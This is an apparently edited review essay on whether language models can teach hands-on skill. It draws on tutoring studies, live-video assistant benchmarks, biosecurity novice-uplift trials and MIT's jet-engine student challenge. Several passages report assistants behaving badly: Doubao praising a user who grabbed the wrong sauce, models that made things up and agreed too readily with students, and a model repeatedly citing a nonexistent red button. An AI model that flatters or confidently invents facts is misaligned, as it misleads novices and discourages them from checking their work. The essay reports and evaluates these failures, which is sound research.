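In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with maths tutoring by text chat. They used real conversations in which a primary-school pupil makes a mistake, each paired with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They gave GPT-4o 320 of these conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a list of steps. They compared this with a three-step framework that earlier researchers had drawn up by interviewing four expert tutors.

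Cho and colleagues then recruited people who had never tutored maths and randomly assigned them to five groups. After exclusions, 456 people remained. Four groups studied some form of guidance, and the fifth saw only example conversations. Everyone then replied to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers calculated how far the novices fell short of experts who had answered the same pupils.

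| Guidance the novices received | Average gap to the experts, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Experts' own account, from interviews | 0.43 |
| Written by the model without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| Written by the model from conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Written by the model from conversations, with no limit on steps | −0.09 |

The last group did about as well as the experts and significantly better than every other group. Its advantage over the group given the experts' own account came from how caring its replies were, since the two groups did not differ significantly in usefulness. The model's list included an instruction to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies in that group opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% among novices whose guidance the model had written without seeing any conversations.

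The experts' framework includes encouraging and motivating the student, but only as two entries in long lists of options. The model seems to have picked out something that experts do regularly and moved it to where a novice would act on it. That is useful, and it could also help in a workshop, where a machinist might wipe every part before measuring it but leave this step out of her instructions because it seems too obvious to mention.

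Bench work differs from this experiment in two ways. First, a chat tutor works entirely in text, so the transcript contains everything the expert did, whereas a transcript of somebody filing a part to fit would leave out most of the skill. Second, anyone can type "Good try" as soon as they are told to, but a novice who learns that experts ease off the pressure near the end of a cut still has to practise doing it. The result therefore supports the idea that models can find habits that experts forget to mention, but it does not show that models can convey physical technique.

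Experienced tutors agreed reasonably well with GPT-4o's overall scores but less well with its usefulness scores, and nobody tested whether pupils learned anything. The tutoring method also needs enough examples. When Cho and colleagues had the model write the replies itself, guidance based on one to three conversations gave poor and unstable results. A craft that a few people practise in private may not leave enough examples for this method.

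### Force, feel and timing

ChatGPT told the Princeton bricklayers that mortar should be like peanut butter. One of them said afterwards that they would rather have seen a video of how runny good mortar is. The comparison gives some idea of the consistency, but the learner can't check it until the mortar is on the trowel, and an experienced mason would judge how it moves as well as how it looks. Another user got a generated picture that showed a tool the wrong way round and later looked up a video to learn how to use it.

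Three of the four ChatGPT users became less confident that they could handle unexpected situations, while nearly everyone in the video group stayed as confident or became more so. The ChatGPT group may have gained a more realistic view of the job. One ChatGPT user reported learning more from mistakes than from ChatGPT, which roughly fits Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge.

None of these studies measured how hard anyone pressed, so the claim that text conveys force badly rests mostly on reasoning. The learner has to match a word like "gently" to a sensation she has not yet felt. A sensor can help, as the welding helmet did for torch movement, but then much of the teaching comes from the sensor.

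WireWay took about nine seconds on average to reply, and up to 36. That is fast enough to answer a wiring question but too slow to guide someone while they solder a joint. For quick actions, a model can only give advice before the attempt or comment afterwards.

### Can a model watch the work?

Live video could solve several of these problems. A model monitoring the bench might detect the backwards brick without being asked. Researchers tested this in several ways during 2026, mostly on kitchen and household tasks.

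In *GuideMe*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,458 videos of people cooking, exercising and handling household objects and equipment. They showed models the latest minute of video and the conversation so far, and the models had to decide whether to speak and what to say. The researchers scored them out of 100, giving zero for silence when the person needed help and grading the content of any reply. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 33.0 when it should have given the next instruction, 20.2 when it should have pointed out an error and 23.1 when it should have explained how to correct one. ByteDance's Doubao model also did worse on errors than on instructions.

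In one of their examples, a person making a pizza in a mug reached for salsa when the recipe called for marinara. Doubao responded, "Great, you've grabbed the pizza sauce" and went on to the next step. It seems to have relied more on the recipe than on the video. Silence would have been better for the person, because praise from a coach gives them a reason to stop checking their work.

These scores came from favourable conditions, because each model normally saw a correct record of the earlier conversation. When Liu and colleagues let models rely on their own earlier remarks, Gemini 3 Pro wrongly stayed silent at 36% of the moments tested, up from 23%, and Doubao at 51%, up from 6%. When the researchers made models decide every second whether to speak, Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 spoke unnecessarily at nearly half of all moments, too often for most people to work with. Newer models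 may do better, but larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones in this test.

Training on the particular task helps much more. Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026), in *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, took a general model and trained it on videos of five simple recipes, including many with mistakes. They measured its performance with an F1 score, which falls when a model misses things and when it raises false alarms. The trained model scored 84.1% and the untrained one 8.9%. (A model also had to place each action at roughly the right time, so 8.9% does not mean that it missed nine mistakes in ten.)

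Even the trained model was weakest at catching the mistakes a learner most needs help with. It identified 28 of 33 steps that somebody had done differently from the recipe, such as using sugar instead of honey. It identified only 11 of 19 slips, which are errors that defeat the purpose of the step, such as pouring water into the wrong bowl. Of the 20 slips it reported, 11 matched a real one. A college where every student assembles the same kit could film enough mistakes to train a model like this, but someone building an unusual machine at home could not.

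*Omni-Life* (2026), another test of live assistants, describes one failure on a task closer to workshop assembly. A user asked a model called DuplexOmni to watch a toy vehicle being put together and point out any mistake in time. The model commented within the first second and then said nothing more, even when the user fitted the digger arm backwards. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a failure, so it shows only that such failures happen, not how often.

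*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on problems where the sensible response was to request a simple action, such as moving an object that blocked the view. The models generally did not ask, whereas a human helper who can't see properly will ask you to move your hand. Larger models were no better, and hints that they could ask helped only slightly. This weakness would also affect advice based on photographs, because a novice often takes the picture from the wrong side.

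These tests score the assistant, not the person it helps. *DigitalCoach* (2026) did measure learners, but the skill it tested was using computer software, not building hardware. Learners coached by models completed fewer milestones and retained fewer skills than those coached by human experts. The models relied more on direct instructions than the experts did, and they failed to keep up with what was happening on the learner's screen. A workbench is probably harder to follow than a screen, so we expect models to fall at least as far short of human teachers there.

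### Is the tacit barrier overstated?

The strongest case that words can convey hands-on skill concerns biological weapons. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, argues that safety assessments are too reassuring because they wrongly assume that making such weapons requires tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people cannot easily put into words.

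They begin with a Norwegian extremist who had no scientific training but taught himself difficult chemistry, largely from the internet, and built a bomb. From this case and past efforts to document laboratory methods, they identify the elements of technical success that a model could describe in words. They then report conversations in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task. The Belfer Center at Harvard similarly states that language models and biological software can substitute for knowledge that used to be tacit and took decades to acquire.

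In *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia finds the RAND paper's treatment of tacit knowledge interesting, but says that what matters is what a person can do at the bench, including all the small decisions that methods sections leave out. He asks whether AI lowers this tacit knowledge barrier or makes the explicit parts of the work "look deceptively easy", and leaves the question open. Participants at a January 2026 expert meeting, reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), also treated tacit laboratory knowledge as real, and listed it among the things that make rigorous testing difficult.

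Part of the disagreement is about definitions. On Turner's account, Brent and McKelvey hold that knowledge stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words, and that tacit knowledge can be broken into separate capabilities, each of which a model might offer guidance on. This view fits relational tacit knowledge well. A model can tell a novice about pin orders, the next step or a likely fault, and the tutoring experiment suggests that it can also bring out habits that experts forget to stress. At least some of this knowledge is therefore probably not a permanent barrier.

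Somatic tacit knowledge is different because it still takes practice to acquire. The man in the Norwegian case troubleshot repeatedly and must have gained practical skill along the way. His success is good evidence that a determined person can sometimes do without a teacher. But it came years before language models existed, so it is weak evidence that they provide uplift. It is also a single case, picked because it succeeded, and should be weighed alongside Kenney's militants, who often could not use what they found online.

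The virology conversations show that models can produce guidance that specialists consider accurate, but not that a novice could follow it. The bricklayers' guidance was also mostly sound, yet it left out the face of the brick. They could see their wall and improvise, which is much harder when the result can't be seen for days.

The live video tests, in which a model congratulated a person in the middle of a mistake, give some support to Turner's worry. The masonry experiment seems to be evidence against it, because people ended up less confident in several respects, but their confidence wasn't measured when the job would have looked deceptively easy, after they had read the instructions and before they started laying bricks. They rated it only before using ChatGPT and after laying the bricks.

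Both sides could be right about different tasks. Written instructions can help a novice a lot when the main difficulty is missing information and each attempt gives a quick, clear result, which also corrects false confidence. Even accurate instructions may change little if the task depends on manual skill, or if failures are slow and hard to interpret. Brent and McKelvey have made a good case that more of the difficulty in biological work comes from missing information than safety assessments assumed. To learn how much difficulty remains once novices have the instructions, researchers have to test them at the bench.

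## What have controlled trials of novices at the bench found?

The best controlled evidence on hands-on skill comes from biology laboratories, not workshops. Governments and AI companies fear that language models could help untrained people make biological weapons, and written tests can no longer rule this out. Luca Righetti of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recalls that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

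Biology also suits controlled trials. Laboratory work takes steady hands and a practised eye, but researchers can divide it into standard tasks, use low-risk materials and score the results with an instrument. Nobody seems to have published an equally large trial in which novices build machines.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

The largest trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences, so many of them already knew some biology.

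Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. Both groups could read forums but not post on them, and nobody could phone, email or message an expert. The models ran without the safety filters that companies normally add, so refusals probably explain little of the result.

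The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety officers but no instructors. The researchers told them what each task should achieve but not how to do it, and made them pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

The trial had five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, getting cells to produce a virus that cannot replicate by itself, and measuring RNA. The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at all three of the middle tasks, called the core tasks. To keep the scoring fair, two couriers collected the samples from both groups, shuffled them and passed them on under code names. Participants knew which group they were in, as they would in any trial of a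 chatbot.

### What the novices managed

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
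| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Four of the 77 people who had language models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who did not (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the difference was not significant.

More than half of the novices who had neither a mentor nor a model succeeded at the cell culture task, using online material and repeated practice. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it difficult, because keeping human cells alive outside the body requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether the cells look healthy, and trainees traditionally learn both from a mentor. The result is evidence against the view that such skills always need an apprenticeship.

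The group with models did better still, at 68.8% against 55.3%. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual cut-off of 5%. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 80% against 63%, and the probability fell below the cut-off. That comparison is less reliable because people dropped out after the random assignment, and those who stayed may have differed between the groups. Both probabilities count only gaps in the models' favour. Counting gaps in either direction would roughly double the first, to about 12%.

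People who had models also succeeded at this task about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. We would expect this if a model mainly helps people find mistakes faster. But models didn't significantly reduce time or attempts on the other tasks.

The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps to see how far people got before they failed. The group with models had a higher completion rate at every step except the final step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because somebody who reaches the sixth step has also completed the first five, so a few extra people who start a task can put their group ahead at every step. An analysis that allowed for the order of the steps put the probability that models helped people advance at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

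Nobody tested the participants without their models afterwards, so the trial measures uplift and not skill transfer. The participants did all the bench work themselves, and many must have learned something from it, but we don't know whether those with models learned more or less than the others.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would complete the core tasks. With 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a rise in success from about 7% to 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%.

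Even if a model had nearly doubled the number of people who finished, the trial would therefore have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

With numbers this small, the result also depends a lot on chance. If two more people with models had finished, that group would have been ahead. The people who finished were also probably unusual. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, we would expect only about two people in each group to manage both. Four people with models and five without managed both, and completed the cell culture as well. This is partly because people who left early failed at everything, but some participants were probably better at bench work. When success depends on a few able people, it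 matters a good deal which group they are assigned to.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to language models would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range, and about an 86% probability that language models helped at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered.

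The trial is much stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Mid-2025 models probably did not triple novices' success on tasks like these, but they may well have raised it by a third. A gain of that size would be welcome in teaching and could still matter for misuse risk.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Participants with access to models sent them 23 prompts a day on average. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and those with models ranked it above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Similarly, the Princeton bricklayer wanted to see how runny good mortar is.

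Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models came to think they were less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the disappointment was probably with the models rather than the work.

The models were weakest on the DNA task. They could give sound step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but assembling DNA also required them to analyse genetic sequences and recommend particular materials, which they often got wrong. People with models requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

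The trial's result has two possible explanations. The novices may have received good advice but lacked the manual skill to follow it, or the advice may have been bad. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out which. Their team was from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

They concentrated on the first part of the DNA task, which was to decide on paper which pieces to join and by what method. Of the 77 people with models, 60 got far enough to request materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct choices. But many people had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people with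 a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

Of the 29 people who chose correctly, about one in five succeeded at the bench on the original count, and as many as two in five on the new count. Most of the remaining failures in this group presumably happened at the bench, so hands-on skill still mattered, but about half of the 60 participants had failed before that skill could make a difference.

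Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have finished the task, compared with 18% in the internet group. This is a rough upper limit. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who spot a wrong plan are likely to be more careful at the bench too.

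Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) take the argument further in another SecureBio article, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to run a whole procedure reliably or recognise common faults, and years of experience to diagnose a fault that nobody has documented. These estimates are expert opinion based on their own time in laboratories, but the trial fits them fairly well. Most novices learned to keep cells alive within eight weeks, and very few got through the whole sequence.

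### A button that did not exist

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an earlier and much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory spent three days trying to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. By the strictest measure, whether an instrument could detect the protein, three people with the model and two without it succeeded, because one person in each group had completed every step without making the protein.

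The groups were so small that one person having a bad day could reverse the result. The researchers describe the study as a pilot and draw no statistical conclusion from it. They also helped people who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what the novices could have done alone.

The study's observations are more useful than its scores. While preparing the study, the researchers had volunteers try a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, because they expected beginners to prefer this to reading. Most found it distracting and went back to text. It also left volunteers badly confused by repeatedly telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none, which the researchers named the "red-button problem".

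An experienced technician would ignore such an instruction, but a beginner can't tell whether the model is wrong, the machine is a different version or she has overlooked something. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, points out that such a confident mistake can waste hours and tempt people into unsafe improvisation. The o1 model used in the pilot seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were often so long and detailed that they slowed people down.

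The researchers also concluded that their task had been too easy to measure uplift well, since most of the internet group eventually completed it. The task in the Cambridge trial was too hard. An effect is easiest to detect when about half of the comparison group succeeds, and planners can't find such a task without first testing it on many novices.

### What the AI Security Institute reports

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run its own studies with novices. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and that those who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed.

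AISI gives no numbers for this claim and does not say how many novices would have succeeded without a model. The link between interaction and success is also hard to interpret. Asking more questions may help, but persistent people probably ask more questions and succeed more often anyway, and people who are making progress have more to ask about. In the Cambridge trial, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

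The institute reports that, on a written task, people without a scientific background who used models to write a laboratory protocol (the step-by-step instructions for an experiment) had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one compared with people who had only the internet. The interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect is clearly real. However, an odds ratio can look larger than the difference in success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the model group succeeded, a rate 2.7 times as high.

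AISI also found that models outscored human experts at diagnosing laboratory problems, first from written descriptions and by mid-2025 from photographs. Novices have to give the model a photograph to benefit from the latter, and in the Cambridge trial 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image. Participants who uploaded more images were no more successful at cell culture, so we can't assume that uploading images would have helped those who uploaded none. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that knowledge alone is far from enough for a model to match the support a PhD researcher can give in the laboratory.

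### Larger gains on screen

Studies of biology tasks done entirely at a computer have found much more uplift. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of difficult problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people without a science background worked through the question sets, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with science backgrounds and some programming experience did the longer tasks, each either with models or with only the internet.

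Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models beat experts with internet access on three of the four question sets that both groups attempted. Models helped less on one of the longer tasks. Scale AI, where several of the researchers worked, thinks this was because everyone had received the most important scientific paper at the start.

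*Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, points out that the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so they still got most answers wrong. Even so, this study's whole interval lies above 2.62, the upper limit of the pooled estimate for bench tasks. The two studies differ in their participants, tasks and scoring, so we can't simply subtract one effect from the other. But they used models from about the same period, and the difference needs an explanation.

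One reason is that an expert wrote the on-screen questions, included the relevant facts and used the right terms. A novice at the bench has to decide whether a cloudy dish is even worth asking about. Even on screen, the models alone often did better than novices using them, so some of the correct information the models could provide was already missing from the novices' answers. At the bench, the novice also has to describe the problem, so more is probably lost.

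Mistakes also do more damage at the bench than on a written test, where a wrong answer loses one mark and doesn't affect the next question. A wrong choice in the laboratory can ruin everything that depends on it, and the novice may not find out for days. Because every step has to be right, the success rate falls even if the advice is usually good. In a hypothetical ten-step procedure, someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will complete all ten only about 35% of the time.

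The remaining reason is manual skill, which is usually what people mean when they say tacit knowledge protects us. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) concludes from the two studies that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. That seems to describe the results accurately, but the transcripts show that some of the trial's failures were also intellectual, because the models got the plan wrong. If newer models plan better, the gap between performance on screen and at the bench should narrow somewhat, even if manual skill doesn't improve.

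*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still describes limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts and calls the laboratory evidence mixed. It adds that how much models help may depend on how much the user already knows. In the Cambridge trial, previous biology experience made no detectable difference to how much models helped with cell culture, but nearly everyone had very little experience, so the trial provides little evidence on this question.

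### What the trial cost, and what people had expected

The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to some written biology tests, and took a team of four more than a year. In the post for METR, Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, says that money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a study well. He adds that most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy once the participants are in place.

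Timing is a harder problem, because AI companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four leading models came out while the trial was running, and when Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were no longer the best available. Righetti therefore proposes running trials about every six months, alongside quicker written tests that companies can repeat for each release. The trials would show whether the written tests were still a good guide.

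He also stresses that a trial measures the model and its user together. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and four hours of training may not have been enough. A person with months of practice, or with software built by someone else around the model, might get more out of it, in which case the trial would understate the risk. The trial also didn't test whether participants could handle several problems that a novice working alone would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up equipment, because the laboratory had already solved them.

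The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, before the results were known, what share of each group would complete the three core tasks.

| Forecasters | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
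| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although there were only 17 virologists and the differences between the kinds of forecaster could be due to chance. After years of doing this work, they may have forgotten how hard it was at first. Experts can also overestimate the difficulty, as Hong and colleagues did when they expected cell culture to be harder for novices than it was. Watching beginners try is therefore a much better way to learn which steps will stop them than asking experts.

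After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure came from wrong advice on points that newer models get right.

No one appears to have published such a repeat by early December 2026. Developers have continued to test new models without novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation of how much of a laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself in a simulated laboratory. The best bench evidence is therefore well over a year old. We can still learn a good deal from it about novices, who have not changed much, but less about what a current model can do for them.

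### From cell cultures to machine parts

Some of these findings should apply to workshops. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture with online material and practice, so a novice builder who succeeds with a model might have managed without it. The evidence that models helped people start and make progress was clearer than the evidence that they helped people finish, so early progress on a hardware project may be a poor guide to whether it will be completed. The red button problem could be worse in a home workshop than in a laboratory, because hobbyists often use old, modified or unusual machines that are rarely covered in a model's training data.

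The biggest difference is how soon the builder finds out about a mistake. Someone who has turned a shaft on a lathe can measure it within a minute and take off a little more if it is too thick, so a learner can make many attempts in an afternoon. A novice in MIT's engine project could check a part in the same way. Cells, however, can look healthy for some time after something has gone wrong. The two people at Los Alamos who completed every step without making the protein found out only from the instrument's results.

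We might therefore expect more novices to succeed with simple hardware than with cell cultures, but models would not necessarily help more. Quick measurements also help novices without a model, who can find their own mistakes and look up the answer, so both groups could do well and the risk ratio could be close to 1.

The laboratory also made some things easier than they are in a workshop. It was already equipped and stocked, whereas a hardware builder usually has to choose tools, find materials and set up machines before making the first part. A model might help with these jobs, but the trial did not cover them. Participants could also repeat a task as often as they liked at no cost to themselves, but a hobbyist who ruins an expensive piece of metal may not buy another.

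Hardware can also fail silently. A weld may look sound but have a void inside, and a solder joint can pass its first test and crack a month later. Parts can each measure correctly and still bind or vibrate when the machine runs at full speed. A novice may not know to test for these faults, and a model would not see them in a photograph. Work with such hidden faults is more comparable to cell culture than to turning parts on a lathe.

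## What happened when students used AI to build jet engines and other machines?

The controlled trials took place in biology laboratories, so the evidence on machines comes from universities, where supervised students have been building hardware with AI help. The most ambitious of these projects began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in January 2026, when 31 undergraduates set out to build small jet engines with language models as their main source of engineering help.

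The organisers called it the JARVIS Challenge, short for Jet-engine AI Research and Validation Intensive Sprint. MIT's department of aeronautics and astronautics advertised it in its *Special Course Listings* as a one-month, non-credit activity in which teams would design, build and run an engine. A jet engine is a hard test of hands-on skill because its parts get very hot and spin very fast with little space between them, so one small error can stop the whole machine.

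### From seven teams to one working engine

Most public information about the project comes from an article by the same department, MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* The students formed seven teams, one entirely of first-years and others mostly of final-year students. Many had never seen the inside of a gas turbine, the type of engine they were going to build. But they were engineering students at MIT, with access to machine shops, outside manufacturers, professional design software and test rigs.

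They also had practically unlimited use of Parley, an MIT service that offers language models from several companies. MIT IS&T's *Parley Now Available to MIT Faculty, Staff, and Students* (2026) lists Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models among them. The service was a pilot in January and opened to the whole university in March, so the students did their design work with models that are now about a year old.

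By the end of the first week, one team had withdrawn and the rest had initial designs, some much better than others. In the second week they had to start on detailed drawings, order parts and build prototypes of the combustor, the chamber where the fuel burns. Of the three finalists, only Fast and Fractured got its small test combustor to light at the first attempt. Its members had never worked on gas turbines before and had relied heavily on AI to compare possible designs.

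The four weeks covered designing the engine and testing a reduced-size combustor, according to a caption in MIT News' *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026), a reprint of the department's article. No team completed an engine in that time, but two finalists had run full engines by the end of May. Supplier problems delayed one finalist, Fast and Fractured, week after week, and when the team ran its engine, the rotor rubbed against the housing and seized. The other team, 811 Crew, won with an engine that started and produced net thrust.

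One team in seven built an engine that worked. The original objective specified an amount of thrust and a number of timed runs, but MIT AeroAstro does not report whether the winning engine met either requirement.

The winners had resisted using AI throughout. Elizabeth Tupaj, one of the team's five members, said it included people who knew the design software, mechanical engineers who "knew how to build anything" and aerospace students who had taken classes on designing gas turbines. Tupaj had also belonged to the MIT Rocket Team, which fired a liquid bi-propellant rocket engine after a seven-year project (MIT AeroAstro, *MIT Rocket Team successfully tests liquid bi-propellant rocket engine*). A rocket engine is a different machine, but working on one gives people some idea of how much can go wrong between a finished drawing and a successful test.

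### What AI helped with, and where it failed

Students used the models mainly to find and organise information. They used them to summarise textbooks, learn design software, find references, set up spreadsheets and compare design options. One team set up an AI agent as its project manager, though MIT AeroAstro does not report how well this worked. Tupaj, whose team was the most sceptical, agreed that AI is "great at finding information". Much of the knowledge students gained this way was relational tacit knowledge.

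Problems began in the second week, when the teams had to settle the details. Students found that the models made things up, agreed with them too readily and reasoned poorly about how physical objects behave. This undermined their confidence and slowed them down. Too much agreement is a particular problem for beginners, who may take it as a reason not to check a design. Tupaj thought a design becomes unreliable as soon as the engineer no longer knows what is going on and the AI is in charge.

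Finding suppliers through AI searches also did not get the team its parts, because those companies had never dealt with the team and had no interest in its tight schedule. The companies that delivered were ones that team members already knew personally. Such relationships are not quite tacit knowledge, but people acquire them in much the same way, by spending time in a trade, and a better answer from a chatbot would not have replaced them.

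Zolti Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory and helped run the challenge, concluded that AI can greatly speed up this kind of engineering but that manufacturing still limited how fast the work could go. Zachary Cordero, another of the professors, said that performance "correlated strongly with year in school". The department has not published the size of this correlation or explained how it measured performance.

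### Why the result cannot tell us the effect of AI

The results don't show how much AI helped, because no teams were assigned to work without it and each team chose how much to use it. The winning team's result therefore doesn't establish that AI is of little use for building engines. A team with no gas turbine experience used AI heavily and still got an engine onto the test stand, but it might have done so without AI.

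That choice depended partly on experience. Younger students used Parley more often and more cleverly, while third- and fourth-year students relied more on what they already knew. A simple comparison of heavy and light users would therefore also compare younger students with older ones, which can be badly misleading. For example, suppose that 200 teams build engines, and that heavy use of AI raises every team's chance of success by ten percentage points.

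| Invented teams | Heavy AI use | Light AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 12 of 20 succeed (60%) | 40 of 80 succeed (50%) |
| Inexperienced | 16 of 80 succeed (20%) | 2 of 20 succeed (10%) |
| All | 28 of 100 succeed (28%) | 42 of 100 succeed (42%) |

Heavy users do better within each row but worse overall, because most of them are inexperienced. The risk ratio for all teams is 0.67, so AI appears to cut the success rate by a third. The opposite error could have occurred if the keenest students had been the most willing to try AI, since heavy users would then have looked good even if the models had contributed nothing.

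How well the models worked for a team also affected how much the team used them. John Zhang, a teaching assistant, noticed that students who couldn't get answers from AI early on became frustrated and formed a lasting opinion that kept them from using it later. So a team with harder questions, or less skill at asking them, could end up using AI little because its early attempts hadn't worked.

Andreea Bobu, another of the professors, described the fastest team as experienced and a heavy user of AI, and said that scepticism had slowed the eventual winners. The fastest team she described seems to be Fast and Fractured, whose members could be called experienced because they were relatively senior students, though they had never worked on a gas turbine. 811 Crew's members were also relatively senior, but they had taken relevant classes, so we cannot tell whether their engine worked because of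 their training, their caution about AI or something else.

The outcome may also have been luck. Only two full engines reached a test, and MIT AeroAstro does not say whether the design, the machining or the assembly made the rotor seize. Fast and Fractured might have won with one more attempt. Of the three finalists, only the two more senior ones reached a full test, but this would happen one time in three if seniority made no difference.

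The students also had help from staff. Professors, teaching assistants and engineers from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory were there to ensure safety, and they reviewed each team's progress every week. Spakovszky tried not to give answers away, but after a presentation he might ask whether the students had heard of a certain way of fitting parts together, and tell them to take in the comment. Even a small hint like this tells students what to look up, which novices often don't know. Once they know the right term, a chatbot can explain it well, but their success is then partly due to the professor.

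All the teams had these reviews, so the hints probably don't explain why some did better than others. Because of the hints, though, JARVIS provides little evidence about what a novice could build with a chatbot and no expert nearby.

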